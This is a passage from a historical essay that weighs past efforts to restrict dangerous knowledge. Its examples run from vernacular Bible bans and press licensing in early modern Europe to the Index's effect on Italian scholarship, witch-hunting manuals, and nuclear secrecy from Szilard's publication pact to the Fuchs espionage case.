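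It is hard to say how much of the war came from Bible reading. The peasants also complained about tithes, rents, forced labour and the loss of common woods, and peasants had conspired in the same part of Germany before Luther wrote anything. Most of the rebels could not read, so they learned what scripture said from preachers. One of their most violent leaders, Thomas Müntzer, was a university-educated priest. The Twelve Articles also offered to withdraw any demand shown to be contrary to scripture, a more careful treatment of the Bible than the drunken table talk More had imagined.

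German readers had also had Bibles long before this. François counts about seventy printed German editions of biblical texts between 1466 and 1522, including eighteen complete Bibles. Berthold's measures in Mainz did not stop them. No comparable uprising followed for more than fifty years.

A defender of restriction could fairly reply that those Bibles mostly belonged to wealthy townspeople, nobles and religious houses, so they do not show what would happen when cheap copies reached everyone. The defender could also point out that they came without Luther's claim that scripture outranked the Church, but would then be conceding that the text alone was not enough to cause a revolt. Officials in the Low Countries acted on roughly that view in the 1520s. They banned Bibles with suspect prologues and marginal notes, along with secret meetings to discuss scripture, but left other vernacular Bibles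 alone. In Germany, Catholic scholars published their own versions, correcting Luther's translation against the Latin.

The record elsewhere is just as mixed. Bohemia had a complete Czech Bible by the 1360s, and a religious war began there in 1419. In Italy, one translation went through at least fifteen editions before the Reformation, and no religious war followed. Spain burned many vernacular Bibles and banned them, probably in 1492, and it escaped the religious wars of the next century. France had some of the worst of those wars, even though the Paris theologians had stopped the printing of new translations in the 1520s. In England, armed Lollards gathered outside London in 1414, five years after Arundel issued his rules. Bible reading may have made disorder more likely where people already had other reasons to rebel, but bans did not reliably prevent disorder.

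The men at Trent knew that experience with Bible translations differed by country. In March 1546 the Spanish cardinal Pedro Pacheco asked the council for a general ban, and other bishops fiercely opposed him. The pope's representatives sent their secretary, Angelo Massarelli, to talk him out of it. Massarelli said that people in Spain and France had learned what scandal translations could bring, but that Germans, Italians and Poles had seen them instruct and improve people. Eighteen years later, Rule IV treated the question as settled by experience everywhere. The first religious war in France, which had broken out in the meantime, may help explain the change, but it can hardly have undone the good results Massarelli had reported from Italy.

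### Luther's turn to the catechism

The revolt frightened Luther too, and he urged the lords to put it down without mercy. The historians Richard Gawthrop and Gerald Strauss argued in 1984 that he and his colleagues then stopped encouraging everyone to read the Bible freely. Instead, the reformers concentrated on the catechism, a short set of questions and answers for people to memorize, and left the interpretation of the Bible largely to pastors. On this account, German Protestants did not seriously promote Bible reading for everyone until the Pietist revival of the late seventeenth century.

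This is strong evidence for the restrictors because it comes from their opponents. Once Luther's followers were responsible for public order, they too decided that beginners needed a guide. But they kept printing Bibles and did not punish people for owning them. They used the catechism to teach untrained readers, which shows that a government worried about misreading had alternatives to a ban.

### What the restrictions cost

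Arundel's rules did little to stop people copying the English Bible by hand. More than 250 manuscripts of the Lollard translation survive, and Hornbeck and Van Dussen call it the most widely copied text in Middle English. Some of the buyers were prominent people, who had less to fear than William Harry. François notes that removing the Lollard prologue and notes made copies acceptable to orthodox readers too. Forrest (2013) reports that literary scholars have nevertheless seen the rules as a watershed. The rules had a clearer effect on printing. While German, Italian, French, Dutch and Czech printers were selling vernacular Bibles, nobody printed one in England. François thinks this held back the English printing industry, because Bibles helped build the trade elsewhere.

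Restricting Bible reading may have done the most harm to literacy. Most of western Europe moved from restricted to mass literacy between about 1500 and 1800, according to EGO's *Literacy* (2011), and Protestant countries tended to be ahead. Brewminate, a history website, reports that the Lutheran duchy of Württemberg went from 89 schools in 1520 to more than 400 by 1600.

The economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann tested the connection in 2009 with data on 452 Prussian counties in the late nineteenth century. More Protestant counties were more literate and more prosperous, and the difference in literacy could account for most of the difference in prosperity. Protestant and Catholic areas might have differed for other reasons, so Becker and Woessmann also used each county's distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town, to predict how Protestant it was. The Reformation had spread from there,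 and they argued that distance had no other important effect on schooling. This analysis also suggested that Protestantism raised literacy.

These findings show what a society may gain when its religion encourages everyone to read, but they don't isolate what Catholic regions lost through Rule IV, because Protestant rulers also built schools and made children attend them. The gap in Prussia also dates from three centuries after Trent, and if Gawthrop and Strauss are right, much of it may have come from the Pietists rather than from Luther. Still, those who restricted Bible reading had not considered the harm to literacy at all, and that harm could easily have outweighed the disorder they hoped to prevent.

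### The Catholic reversal and the historians' defence

The Catholic Church gave up the restriction slowly. In 1757 the Roman office in charge of the Index allowed vernacular Bibles that Rome had approved or that carried notes drawn from the Church Fathers or learned Catholic writers. In the 1890s Pope Leo XIII revised the rules on forbidden books, saying he wanted to make them "somewhat milder" without altering their nature (*The Great Encyclical Letters of Pope Leo XIII*). *Dei Verbum*, which the Second Vatican Council issued in 1965, called for all the faithful to have easy access to scripture, urged them to read it often, and asked for translations with adequate notes. The Church still held that scripture was difficult, but it now explained the text to readers instead of choosing who could have it.

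This does not prove that the rule was wrong in 1564. By 1965 most European Catholics had been to school, and a dispute about the sacraments was no longer likely to start a war. But schooling had spread earlier in many places where the authorities encouraged people to read, so while the Church waited for its readers to become competent, its own rule partly discouraged them from doing so.

Before Trent, lay people in much of Europe read the Bible in their own languages, and the Catholic Church had no general ban on doing so. François and other recent historians have shown this, refuting Luther's claim, which Protestant writers repeated for centuries, that the Bible had been largely unavailable to ordinary people before him. Even a letter of 1199 by Pope Innocent III, which opponents of translation later cited as a ban, condemned secret meetings and unlicensed preaching rather than reading.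 Ham makes a popular version of this case in *Did the Catholic Church Ban the Bible*, arguing that critics have mistaken a series of local measures for a universal policy.

The correction is fair to the medieval Church, but it makes the later rules harder to defend. If Italians and Germans had read the Bible for generations without the predicted results, the authorities of 1564 and 1596 had evidence that Arundel lacked. In *Thomas Cranmer's Preface to the Great Bible, 1540*, the archbishop drew a similar distinction among his contemporaries. He thought people who had hesitated when the English Bible first appeared were "worthy pardon", but he had no patience with those who still opposed it. By that standard Arundel has the better excuse. He faced a new translation by people he had reason to consider heretics, and he allowed for the approval of another one. Rome tightened its rule in 1596,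 after Italians had been reading printed Bibles for more than a century.

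## Licensing the printing press

The printing press made the problem of untrained readers much larger because it could supply them with any text cheaply. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz in about 1450. The Italian scholar Benedetto Brugnoli, quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, later estimated that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could once have copied in a year. By his estimate, each printer could produce at least sixty times as many books as a copyist in the same time.

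People who wanted officials to check books before publication relied on three premises:

1. Printing multiplies errors faster than anyone can answer them.
2. Printers publish whatever sells, so they will not hold back harmful books themselves.
3. Nobody can recall a book once copies are on sale, so only a check before printing comes in time.

For the argument to hold, the examiner must also be better than the author at recognising errors and have no reason besides errors to refuse a book. Supporters of the argument seldom stated this premise.

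### From Pliny to the Index

Niccolò Perotti, an Italian archbishop and Latin scholar, made the first known call for press censorship because of bad editing. In 1470 or 1471 he read a new Roman edition of Pliny's *Natural History*, an ancient encyclopaedia, and found it full of mistakes. According to an account quoted in History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*, he had thought printing a great gift to mankind until he saw that men of little learning could publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies. He wanted the pope to appoint a competent scholar, by which he meant himself, to supervise every text printed in Rome.

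Nothing came of the proposal, but in 1473 Perotti edited Pliny for the same printers. Monfasani (1988) records in *The First Call for Press Censorship* that a rival then accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places and cited the four hundred copies in circulation as evidence. If the rival was even partly right, the edition supported Perotti's fear that a press would multiply mistakes, but gave much less support to his claim that a learned supervisor would catch them.

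Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, reports that Venice left its printers almost uncontrolled until 1515, when it appointed an official to revise books, and that he was mainly concerned with their quality. Authorities elsewhere were more worried about obedience. In 1478 the town fathers of Cologne sued to stop the distribution of a book that challenged them. A year later the pope let the University of Cologne police the book trade, at its own request.

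Innocent VIII issued the first papal bull on printing in 1487, according to History of Information. Alexander VI followed in 1501 with a bull aimed especially at four German archbishoprics. It required approval before printing but covered only questions of faith, according to History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship*. In 1515, Leo X extended the system to every book in every diocese through the Fifth Lateran Council's decree *On printing books*. He praised printing for making learning cheap, and said he only wanted to stop "poisons" from mixing with medicines. A bishop or his delegate and the local inquisitor had to examine each book. A printer who published without this examination faced excommunication, a year's suspension, the burning of his stock and a fine of a hundred ducats towards building St Peter's in Rome.

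Leo's decree sensibly required examiners to give their approval free of charge and without delay, or face excommunication themselves, so they could not profit by holding up a harmless book. But Leo's reasons for the decree included attacks on the reputations of "prominent persons of rank" as well as errors of faith, and protecting important people from criticism is quite a different purpose from protecting souls.

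The decree failed its first serious test in 1517, when Luther attacked the sale of indulgences and printers in several German towns were selling his theses within weeks. Licensing worked only where the local ruler was willing to enforce it. Catholic authorities therefore began publishing lists of books that nobody should print, sell or own. The University of Paris issued one in 1544, and Rome issued its first Index in 1559.

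The Church stopped enforcing the Index as law in 1966, but the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Notification regarding the abolition of the Index of books* (1966) left it "morally binding" as a warning to conscience. NZPA-Reuter's newspaper article *Banned Books* reported that reading a listed book was no longer illegal but was still a sin.

### The bargain between the Crown and the Stationers

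In England the Crown left much of the enforcement to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers, binders and booksellers. The Crown wanted to know who was printing what but had no police force to search workshops. The Stationers knew every workshop in London and wanted to keep competitors out, but as a guild they had little power over non-members.

In 1557 Mary I gave the Company a royal charter that limited printing in England to its members and people with a special grant from the Crown. The Company's officers could search premises, seize illegal books and imprison offenders. Members also registered with the Company the titles they meant to publish, and whoever registered a title first gained the sole right to print it, with no time limit. Officers searching for seditious books could therefore also find pirated ones.

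Elizabeth I's government tightened the arrangement through Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury. The court's 1586 decree confined printing to London, apart from one press at each of the two universities, and required the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London to approve most books. It also banned new presses until the archbishop and bishop thought the number of presses had fallen far enough. A second decree in 1637 allowed only twenty master printers outside the universities and the royal printing house, and set whipping and the pillory as punishments for unlicensed printers.

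Limiting the number of presses helped both the Crown, which had fewer workshops to watch, and the surviving printers, who had fewer rivals. The motive is therefore hard to infer from the limit alone. A government concerned only with sedition might well have chosen the same limit, but it would have had less reason to give a few London booksellers a permanent monopoly on Latin classics that had circulated for over a thousand years.

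Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, as it moved towards war with Charles I, and licensing collapsed. London printers produced large numbers of pamphlets on religion and politics. The Stationers petitioned for the return of controls, complaining of disorder and piracy, and in June 1643 Parliament restored licensing, this time with its own examiners.

### Milton's objections and exceptions

John Milton broke the new order by publishing a pamphlet in favour of divorce without a licence, and the Stationers complained about him to Parliament. He replied in November 1644 with *Areopagitica*, which he also published without a licence.

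Much of Milton's argument is practical. He pointed out that a royalist newspaper was circulating in London every week despite the licensers. If Parliament wanted to protect people's morals, he thought, it would also have to license songs, dances and conversation. He was especially scornful of the licensers themselves. The work required a learned and judicious person, he argued, but anyone like that would soon refuse to spend his days reading bad manuscripts, so the job would go to people who were ignorant, overbearing or corrupt. An author who thought of an improvement while the book was at the press would also have to trudge back to the licenser for permission.

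Milton also thought, as Mill did two centuries later, that readers needed to meet bad arguments, and he was confident that truth would defeat falsehood in an open contest. His confidence is the weakest part of his case, because he gave little evidence for it and did not ask how long the contest would take. Supporters of licensing could accept that truth wins in the end and still worry about what people would do in the meantime.

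Milton made large exceptions to the freedom he defended. He would not tolerate anything absolutely impious or evil, nor "popery", because he thought Catholics would suppress every other religion and government if they could. He was treating Catholic ideas as too dangerous for ordinary debate, and licensers gave a similar reason for restricting other writers. His main objection was to prior restraint. He accepted an earlier rule that printers must register their names, and was content for the authorities to burn a harmful book and punish those responsible after it appeared. He also supported each owner's exclusive right to his own "copy", although he suspected that old monopolists in the book trade had been behind the licensing order of 1643.

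Parliament ignored him. By 1651 Milton was working for the new republican government, and for about a year he licensed its official newspaper.

### The Act of 1662 and Locke's memorandum

When the monarchy returned in 1660, several groups in the book trade tried to exploit Charles II's fear of sedition. A group of printers who resented the booksellers' control of the Stationers' Company asked for their own company as "the only means of preventing" seditious and heretical printing, but they did not get one (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*). The king urged the House of Commons to pass a licensing law quickly because he believed an excessively free press had been a major cause of the rebellion against his father.

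The timing only partly supports him. The Scots rebelled in 1638, a year after the strictest of the Star Chamber decrees. Charles I had already lost control of events when licensing collapsed in 1641, and it collapsed largely because his government was breaking down. The pamphlets that followed certainly helped both sides recruit and may have made compromise harder.

The Licensing Act of 1662 restored most of the 1637 system with milder penalties and confirmed the Stationers' rights. An earlier bill had failed because the Lords wanted their houses exempt from searches and the Commons would not agree. Under the final Act, officials needed a special warrant from the king or a secretary of state to search a peer's house. Seditious pamphlets were just as dangerous in a peer's house as elsewhere, so the Lords' influence better explains this protection.

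Roger L'Estrange, who became the king's Surveyor of the Press in 1663, thought the Crown was wrong to rely on the Stationers' Company because its printers and booksellers were themselves undermining the controls. If printers follow profit, as the second premise of the case for licensing holds, they will search hard for books that compete with their own and less hard for illegal books that they or their friends are selling.

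The Act lapsed in 1679 and Parliament revived it in 1685. Each renewal in the early 1690s brought more complaints, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The philosopher John Locke wrote to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, asking him to look after book buyers as well as booksellers. In 1694 he followed this with a clause-by-clause memorandum on the Act.

Locke thought people should be free to print whatever they were free to say and should answer to the law afterwards. He suggested making printers put their names on their books so that the authorities could find them. But as Deazley points out, he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose members owned the rights to the ancient authors, printed them badly and charged scholars too much for them. Locke thought it absurd for any living person to own the works of writers who had died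 before printing existed. He proposed that publishers who bought a text from its author should keep the rights for a limited time, perhaps 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

In February 1695 the Commons refused to renew the Act. The Lords tried to restore it, and Clarke delivered the Commons' reasons for refusing, which closely followed Locke's. The Commons argued that the Act had failed to achieve its purpose and that the ordinary courts could already punish seditious authors. Most of their other objections concerned restraint of trade and the Stationers' abuses. The Lords gave way on 18 April. The Victorian historian Macaulay, quoted by Kazan, complained that "not a word is said" on the great question of whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse.

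The Stationers had enforced censorship for well over a century partly because of their monopoly, but objections to that monopoly eventually helped persuade Parliament to abolish the censorship. After 1695 the Company asked for protection on other grounds. In 1710 it got the Statute of Anne, the first modern copyright law, which limited exclusive rights to a fixed number of years and did not require anyone to approve a book's contents.

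History of Information attributes the growth of English newspapers to the end of licensing, and London had a daily paper by 1702. The government still prosecuted writers for seditious libel. Supporters of the exiled Stuart kings rebelled in 1715 and 1745, but both risings failed, and England did not have another civil war. This makes Charles II's claim look much weaker, because far more people could read far more political argument than in the 1640s. But England also had a stronger state and a more settled constitution by then, so it does not prove that licensing had always been useless.

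### What the Index cost Italy

Milton had visited Italy in the late 1630s and met Galileo, whom the Inquisition was holding under house arrest. Italian scholars told him that censorship had left them writing nothing but "flattery and fustian". Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tested a version of this complaint. They listed scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted the editions of each one's work in modern library catalogues, and checked which of them appeared on the Church's lists of forbidden books.

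The table gives the median number of publications for scholars who published anything.

| Scholars active in | 1400–69 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| Europe as a whole | 27 | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

Italy's output per scholar fell by more than 60 per cent after the Index began. The number of published Italian scholars stayed between 773 and 782 over the same three periods, so the fall does not come simply from counting more minor authors. In the sixteenth century, authors whose books the Church banned were much more productive, on average, than the others. Both that gap and the share of authors censored later shrank.

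These figures alone can't show that the Index was responsible, because Italy also suffered plagues, wars and the loss of trade to the Atlantic. Blasutto and de la Croix therefore built a mathematical model in which each generation learns from the books it inherits and printers choose between safe and unorthodox work. In the model, suppressing 18 per cent of unorthodox books was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52 per cent before the Index to 29 per cent by 1680–1750. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher. The logarithm gives less weight to extremely prolific authors, so this does not mean 43 per cent more books. If Italian incomes had not fallen, the same measure would have been only 12 per cent higher.

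About half of the loss came from talented people moving into safer subjects, so the books they would otherwise have written never reached a censor. The exact size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe an uncensored Italy, but other research points the same way. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, compared Venetian printers who had specialised in risky books with those who had not, before and after the city tightened its controls in 1547. According to Blasutto and de la Croix, it found that censorship had a lasting effect on how much was published.

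The Church wanted to stop the spread of Protestant ideas, and by that standard the Index did fairly well. In *Freedom of the Press*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert used newly digitised records of all the books the Church censored during the Counter-Reformation, its long campaign against Protestantism. In a summary of the results, Becker and colleagues called censorship "a mixed blessing" for the Church, which had quelled dissent but lost creative minds as a result. The Church also banned works on the earth's motion round the sun, atoms and early calculus, giving up a great deal of knowledge to protect doctrines that Catholics later managed without.

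### The supposed Ottoman ban

Writers on the harm done by restricting print often cite the Ottoman Empire. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing there in the 1480s, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Muslims in the empire had no press of their own until 1727. The story holds that the empire then fell behind Europe because it had rejected the most important invention of the age.

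Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, found that the two printing bans attributed to Ottoman sultans were a rumour. It began among early modern Europeans trying to explain why Ottomans did not print. Ottoman writers adopted it in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians repeated it until it looked like an established fact. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by 1493 and in Salonica from 1512.

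The Ottomans may have imposed narrower limits on printing. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes an early European report that the Ottomans thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. He also mentions the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that the rules only kept non-Muslims from printing in the language of the ruling Muslims. The sultan permitted a Muslim press in 1727, in a decree that listed as many as ten benefits of printing, but the press did not lead to a large industry. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real start of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. If a decree in favour of printing had so little effect, a shortage of willing readers and publishers probably explains more of the delay than a ban does.

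### Printed manuals and witch trials

Supporters of licensing were right that printing could spread deadly errors. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. People had believed in witches for centuries, but large hunts became common only after printing arrived. In 1487 the German inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus Maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"), which described witches as a satanic conspiracy and taught judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict them. Printers had produced 28 editions by 1650.

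A team of sociologists compared the dates of these editions with the first recorded witch trials in 553 Central European cities, allowing for religious wars, bad harvests and local government. The odds that a city would begin holding trials were about 30 per cent higher when printers had issued 2.8 editions in the previous ten years than when they had issued the average of 1.1. Cities were also more likely to begin trials after their neighbours had, and well-connected trading cities were especially likely to.

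The evidence on Kramer's manual itself is weaker than the evidence on neighbours. The number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so the result could partly reflect something else that changed over the same decades. Living closer to a town that printed the manual made no difference, but this may be a poor test because books travel easily. There is also direct evidence from the courts. Nuremberg's council consulted the manual in 1489 when considering charges against local people, and the authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s. Print probably made the persecution worse rather than starting it.

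Licensing would hardly have stopped Kramer, because the examiners were looking for heresy and he was offering to help them find it. His book carried a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from theologians at Cologne, whose university had been policing the press since 1479. Historians suspect that he embellished the endorsement, but the bull was genuine, issued by Innocent VIII in 1484, three years before his bull on printing. One of the most effective books against the witch trials came from Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned women and believed they were innocent. He published it in 1631, anonymously and without his order's permission.

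## Keeping nuclear weapons knowledge from enemies

In early 1939 a few physicists began to fear that if they published what they learned next, Nazi Germany would use it to build a bomb. Chemists in Berlin had just found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases a great deal of energy. The physicists were worried about spreading accurate information, whereas the censors of books had worried that readers would believe something false.

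The argument for secrecy depended on three claims: that an atomic bomb was powerful enough to decide a war, that the enemy lacked some specific knowledge it could not quickly find for itself, and that withholding this knowledge would delay the enemy long enough to be useful. After August 1945 hardly anyone doubted the bomb's power. The other two claims are harder to assess, because a country needs much more than knowledge to make a bomb.

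### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been worrying about this since 1933, when he fled to England from the Nazis and thought of the chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that set off more. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work, and at that point they were right. His patents also made them suspect that he was after money.

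When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his fears to Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi thought a uranium nucleus probably released too few neutrons for a chain reaction, and he dismissed the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

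On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying fission. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, but weeks passed without one. Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. In March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

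The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal not to print them yet. Szilard's friends now proposed a better scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing and laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

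Joliot turned them down. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he strongly doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact seemingly organised by two refugees. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed for research on nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. He also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American press release made things worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already made the French discovery.

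Joliot's team believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same measurement, but only the Columbia group was, and it had agreed to wait. Their belief illustrates the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe reject, that somebody else will soon publish the same result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about two and a half). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Other groups would have made the measurement eventually, so the paper probably brought these programmes forward rather than causing them.

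Once war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans carried on. Szilard withheld his own long paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor of the kind they planned needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would do. When Szilard asked them to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. He complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked him to.

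In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley about a new element made from uranium. The Berkeley researchers had not noticed that their work suggested a new bomb material, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then asking journal editors to send him papers on fission, which a committee of physicists would release or hold back. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's own history of the bomb project, reproduced by Atomic Archive, calls this arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and stresses that it was voluntary.

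The papers physicists withheld included the first reports of plutonium, from early 1941. APS News (2024) says that John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, later listed 18 letters and articles for publication and gave the president of the American Physical Society a last chance to stop him. Unlike London's Stationers, who had profited from the restrictions they enforced, these physicists delayed getting credit for some of the most important work of their lives.

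### Did the secret carbon measurement mislead Germany?

In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. The German project relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water, and never had enough of it. Weart wrote in 1976 that if Fermi and Anderson had published their figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". Many accounts have repeated the story that Bothe blundered and that American secrecy kept anyone from correcting his mistake.

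Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern methods. They found that his apparatus was sound. Part of his error came from an inaccurate pre-war figure that Fermi also used, but the main cause was his graphite, which contained more neutron-absorbing impurities than any that Fermi's group considered. American manufacturers also said they could not make purer graphite, until physicists found a company in Pennsylvania with an unusually pure raw material and the government gave the work its highest wartime priority. Germany's best graphite maker had also relied on American raw material, but lost that supply in January 1940, before Fermi had any result to keep secret.

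The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that carbon was suitable and that impurities were to blame for Bothe's result. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the impurities a few months after Bothe's test. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about them but still thought making purer carbon was practically impossible. American secrecy therefore protected a fact that the Germans largely worked out for themselves and could not use.

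Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, agree that heavy water was the right choice for Germany but think there was no bomb programme to mislead. They put the German project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks, while the American project cost about 2 billion dollars. German physicists read the Berkeley paper of June 1940, the kind of publication Szilard had been trying to stop. It gave them a possible route to a bomb, but they never developed a realistic idea of how one would work.

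The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists worked harder than that. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises his view that Germany had no equivalent of the American project because officials and scientists believed they could not finish a bomb in time for the war. Popp and colleagues disagree with him about how hard the Germans tried, but the missing carbon measurement matters little in either account.

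Szilard could not have known any of this in 1940. Germany had excellent physicists, and delaying a few papers did little harm, so the secrecy was justified at the time even though it probably changed little.

### What the silence revealed

The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to the research it was meant to hide. By 1942 he had noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission, although the subject had excited physicists three years earlier. He correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to do the same.

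It is unclear how much his letter mattered. In Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, the physicist Abraham Pais reports that a veteran of the Soviet project thought it may have played some role. Stalin already had other information when he questioned four leading scientists about the bomb in November 1942 and decided to start a project. A steady supply of harmless papers might have hidden the gap in the journals, but most of the physicists who could have written them had moved to war work.

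### The Smyth Report and the law of 1946

In 1942 the American army took over the Manhattan Project, the effort to build the bomb, and replaced the physicists' voluntary arrangement with guards, censors and strict rules about who could know what. The fullest account of what followed is *Restricted Data* (2021) by the historian Alex Wellerstein. According to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's 2021 review of the book, Wellerstein guesses that about 1 per cent of the project's employees knew they were making an atomic weapon. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted to keep as much as possible from "all other nations", including the Soviet Union and, Wellerstein thinks, Britain.

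Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation. Officials had decided that everything in it was already common knowledge among scientists, would soon come out anyway, or would not help another country much. The report also showed people who had worked on the bomb what they could discuss safely. Inference (2021) suggests the report mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the material for a bomb.

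Many scientists from the project wanted to go further, arguing that there was "no secret to be kept" (quoted in Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*). Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to prove this by working out for themselves how the bomb functioned and publishing the result. President Truman privately agreed that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that what needed protecting was the practical methods of production, which scientists or diplomats could not give away by sending formulas.

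As an alternative to secrecy, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed an international authority to control uranium and the plants that processed it. Once the authority was in place, knowledge could circulate freely. Wellerstein points out that facts are easy to hide and pass on, while thousands of tons of ore are hard to hide. The Soviet Union rejected the American version of the plan, which came with conditions it could not accept. It proposed a ban on all atomic weapons instead, which the United States rejected.

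Congress meanwhile chose to control knowledge. While a committee was drafting the law, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, reports Wellerstein's view that the new legal category of "restricted data" might never have existed without that leak. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined restricted data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons", along with data on producing bomb material or using it for power. Anyone who shared such data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death.

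Earlier government secrets had been specific and temporary, but this law covered a whole subject indefinitely. The phrase "born secret" came later, and Wellerstein, quoted in *How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021), says more cautiously that the law was "open to the interpretation" that such data are secret from the start. Officials soon also classified facts that might merely damage their own position, including experiments on patients.

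The new Atomic Energy Commission also had to decide what to do when outsiders wrote about bombs using public sources. Cutting a passage would confirm that it was accurate and important, while approving an article would seem to endorse everything in it. The commission usually preferred to say "no comment", but in 1950 it made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue containing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. Bethe had been careful to reveal nothing secret, but the commission thought it was revealing enough that someone of his standing was writing about the subject.

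### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

The strictest secrecy of the war had already failed by then. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. He confessed in January 1950. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was stunned that the spy had been "in the middle" of the project. Four days after the written confession, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) notes that Fuchs had attended the Los Alamos conference that reviewed the weapon's early designs.

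The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Estimates of how much time Fuchs and other spies saved are surprisingly close. Lilienthal's successor, Gordon Dean, put it at one to two years, according to a November 1950 newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). Decades later Flerov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, said "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).

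Dean was explaining how a rival had caught up so quickly, while Flerov was defending the achievements of Soviet scientists, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. Historians give similar figures. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard account of the Soviet project, thought espionage saved "months or even years", in the words of the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years.

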